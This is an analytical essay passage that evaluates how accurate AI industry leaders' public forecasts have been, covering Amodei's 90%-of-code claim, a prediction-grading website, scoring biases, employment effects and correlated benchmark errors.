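Amodei rated his own prediction as more accurate than the evidence supported. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction that AI would write 90% of code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that listeners shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts inside his own company, and recommended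 relying on Anthropic's formal publications. It also worried that if powerful AI didn't arrive by early 2027, when Anthropic expected it, the company would be slow to admit this.

Some critics unfairly faulted Amodei for a prediction he never made. He complained that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In the March 2025 answer containing his actual prediction, he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether the design was secure, and that this would make them more productive at first. He thought AI would take over those remaining tasks only later.

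Having AI write a large share of the code also saves less work than that share suggests. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI takes over nine-tenths of that without needing any supervision. The same work would then take 64% of a week, making the engineer about 1.6 times as productive. Redwood Research guessed that productivity would less than double when AI writes 90% of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. By September 2026, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at about a quarter, much lower than Claude's share of the code (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

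### Why the loudest predictions look worse

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much less favorable impression than Todd does. The website tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one of those five had come true.

| Prediction | Verdict | What a different reading would change |
|---|---|---|
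| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years | missed | the Ledger counted radiologists' jobs, not how well AI reads scans |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | missed | little |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | missed | Altman wrote that this "may" happen, and many programmers used agents that year |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | missed | whose code, and which code |
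| Eliezer Yudkowsky: AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | came true | little |

The Ledger's verdict on Hinton depends on reading his claim about AI's ability as a claim about employment. That reading is defensible, because Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But it would have grown even if AI had become better at reading scans, as long as hospitals still needed people to do the rest of the job.

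Listing only sensational predictions also lowers the measured success rate. Suppose leaders make 90 ordinary predictions, of which 80% come true, and ten sensational ones, of which 20% come true, so 74 of the 100 come true overall. A website that lists only the sensational ones will report a success rate of 20%, even if every verdict on it is correct.

The record is also biased because predictions with the shortest deadlines usually settle first. Musk's claim about 2025 has already failed. The Ledger also lists Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away and Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years, but it is too early to judge either. Someone who predicts nothing before 2035 can't miss a deadline before then, even if events are moving much faster than they expected.

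Pass-or-fail grading also ignores how late a prediction came true. If a forecaster makes five predictions for six months ahead and they come true after 7, 9, 11, 14 and 18 months, all five count as failures when graded at the deadline. Todd would say that they took about twice as long as predicted. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Todd's helps someone estimate when the next prediction will come true.

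Musk's record would look poor under almost any scoring method. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". The list also includes an anonymous enthusiast who was too optimistic, expecting AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score the list gives is about 37%. So Todd's finding that only leaders were too optimistic applies to groups of forecasters, not to everyone who posts about AI.

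### Capability and the economy

The developers have a better record mainly on claims about what AI can do. Claims about jobs and economic growth also depend on the human and organisational limits that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise. One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, quoted by Gizmodo, likewise expected thousands of bottlenecks that nobody would notice until AI had sped up everything around them.

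Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and they were right. Amodei's best-known warning about jobs, first made in 2025, is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The early end of that range has passed without such a collapse, and the late end is still years away. His accurate forecasts about programming don't show that this one is right, because it depends on how employers use AI as well as on what AI can do.

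Sacher and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff and the American public, and their results suggest that this second step should be checked separately. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar in both groups, even though Anthropic's staff expected far more from AI. If people are wrong about how AI's abilities affect unemployment, both groups share the mistake, and better forecasts of those abilities wouldn't correct it.

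Unlike the other economic measures, revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI gets more impressive as fast as optimists predict and more useful as slowly as sceptics predict. The revenue growth is evidence against the claim about usefulness. But it is compatible with stable employment, because companies can spend heavily on AI before it changes how many people they employ.

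### What a good record proves

If developments tend to take one to three times as long as AI leaders predict, a listener can adjust the leaders' next forecast by the same factor. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two or three years. Multiplying that time by one to three gives a date between January 2027 and January 2034. If progress instead runs at 75% of the predicted pace, the figure for AI 2027, the date falls between September 2027 and January 2029.

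The first of those ranges is seven years wide, so the size of the bias is known only roughly. The correction also comes mostly from short forecasts about fairly measurable things. A six-month forecast can be wrong because one model is late, but AGI may turn out to need an idea that nobody has had yet, and the 18-month record doesn't show how long finding it would take.

A good record also doesn't show that the leaders reached their forecasts independently, since they could have done well by all extrapolating METR's graph.

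Testing whether the leaders' predictions are independent requires comparing their mistakes. Suppose two leaders answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would probably miss entirely different questions. If both missed the same two, they probably relied on the same evidence or assumption. Nobody can yet run this test properly, because the leaders have rarely forecast the same measurable results for the same dates.

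The outsiders' mistakes were clearly related. The median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers was decades too late, so the size of the group didn't help. Superforecasters, experts and the public mostly erred in the same direction about mathematics, programming and time horizons. Todd's account of his own errors suggests one possible cause, which is that he expected unusually fast progress to slow down. None of these groups needed slow progress to raise money, so their agreement was misleading even without the motive that makes people suspicious of the developers.

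The developers' predictions were slightly biased towards fast progress, and independent experts' predictions were more strongly biased towards slow progress. Actual progress often fell between the two, so someone who consulted both groups would have had a better chance of predicting it accurately than someone who distrusted the developers and consulted only independent experts.

The record covers only one period of one trend. A model that improves on one of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and time horizons usually improves on the others. Most forecasters did either well or badly on all three, depending on whether they expected the faster trend to continue or to slow. Epoch AI noted that scores on its five benchmarks were quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. By the formula for overlapping errors, five tests with a correlation of 0.6 provide about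 as much evidence as one and a half independent tests.

Even a leader who ignored the evidence and always predicted fast progress would have scored well in this period. For example, Altman's November 2024 claim that "there is no wall" held up well over the following two years. He may have known something from inside OpenAI, or he may have said what the head of an AI company would always say. We could tell these explanations apart only if progress slowed sharply, because a leader who was following the evidence would then start to predict slower progress.
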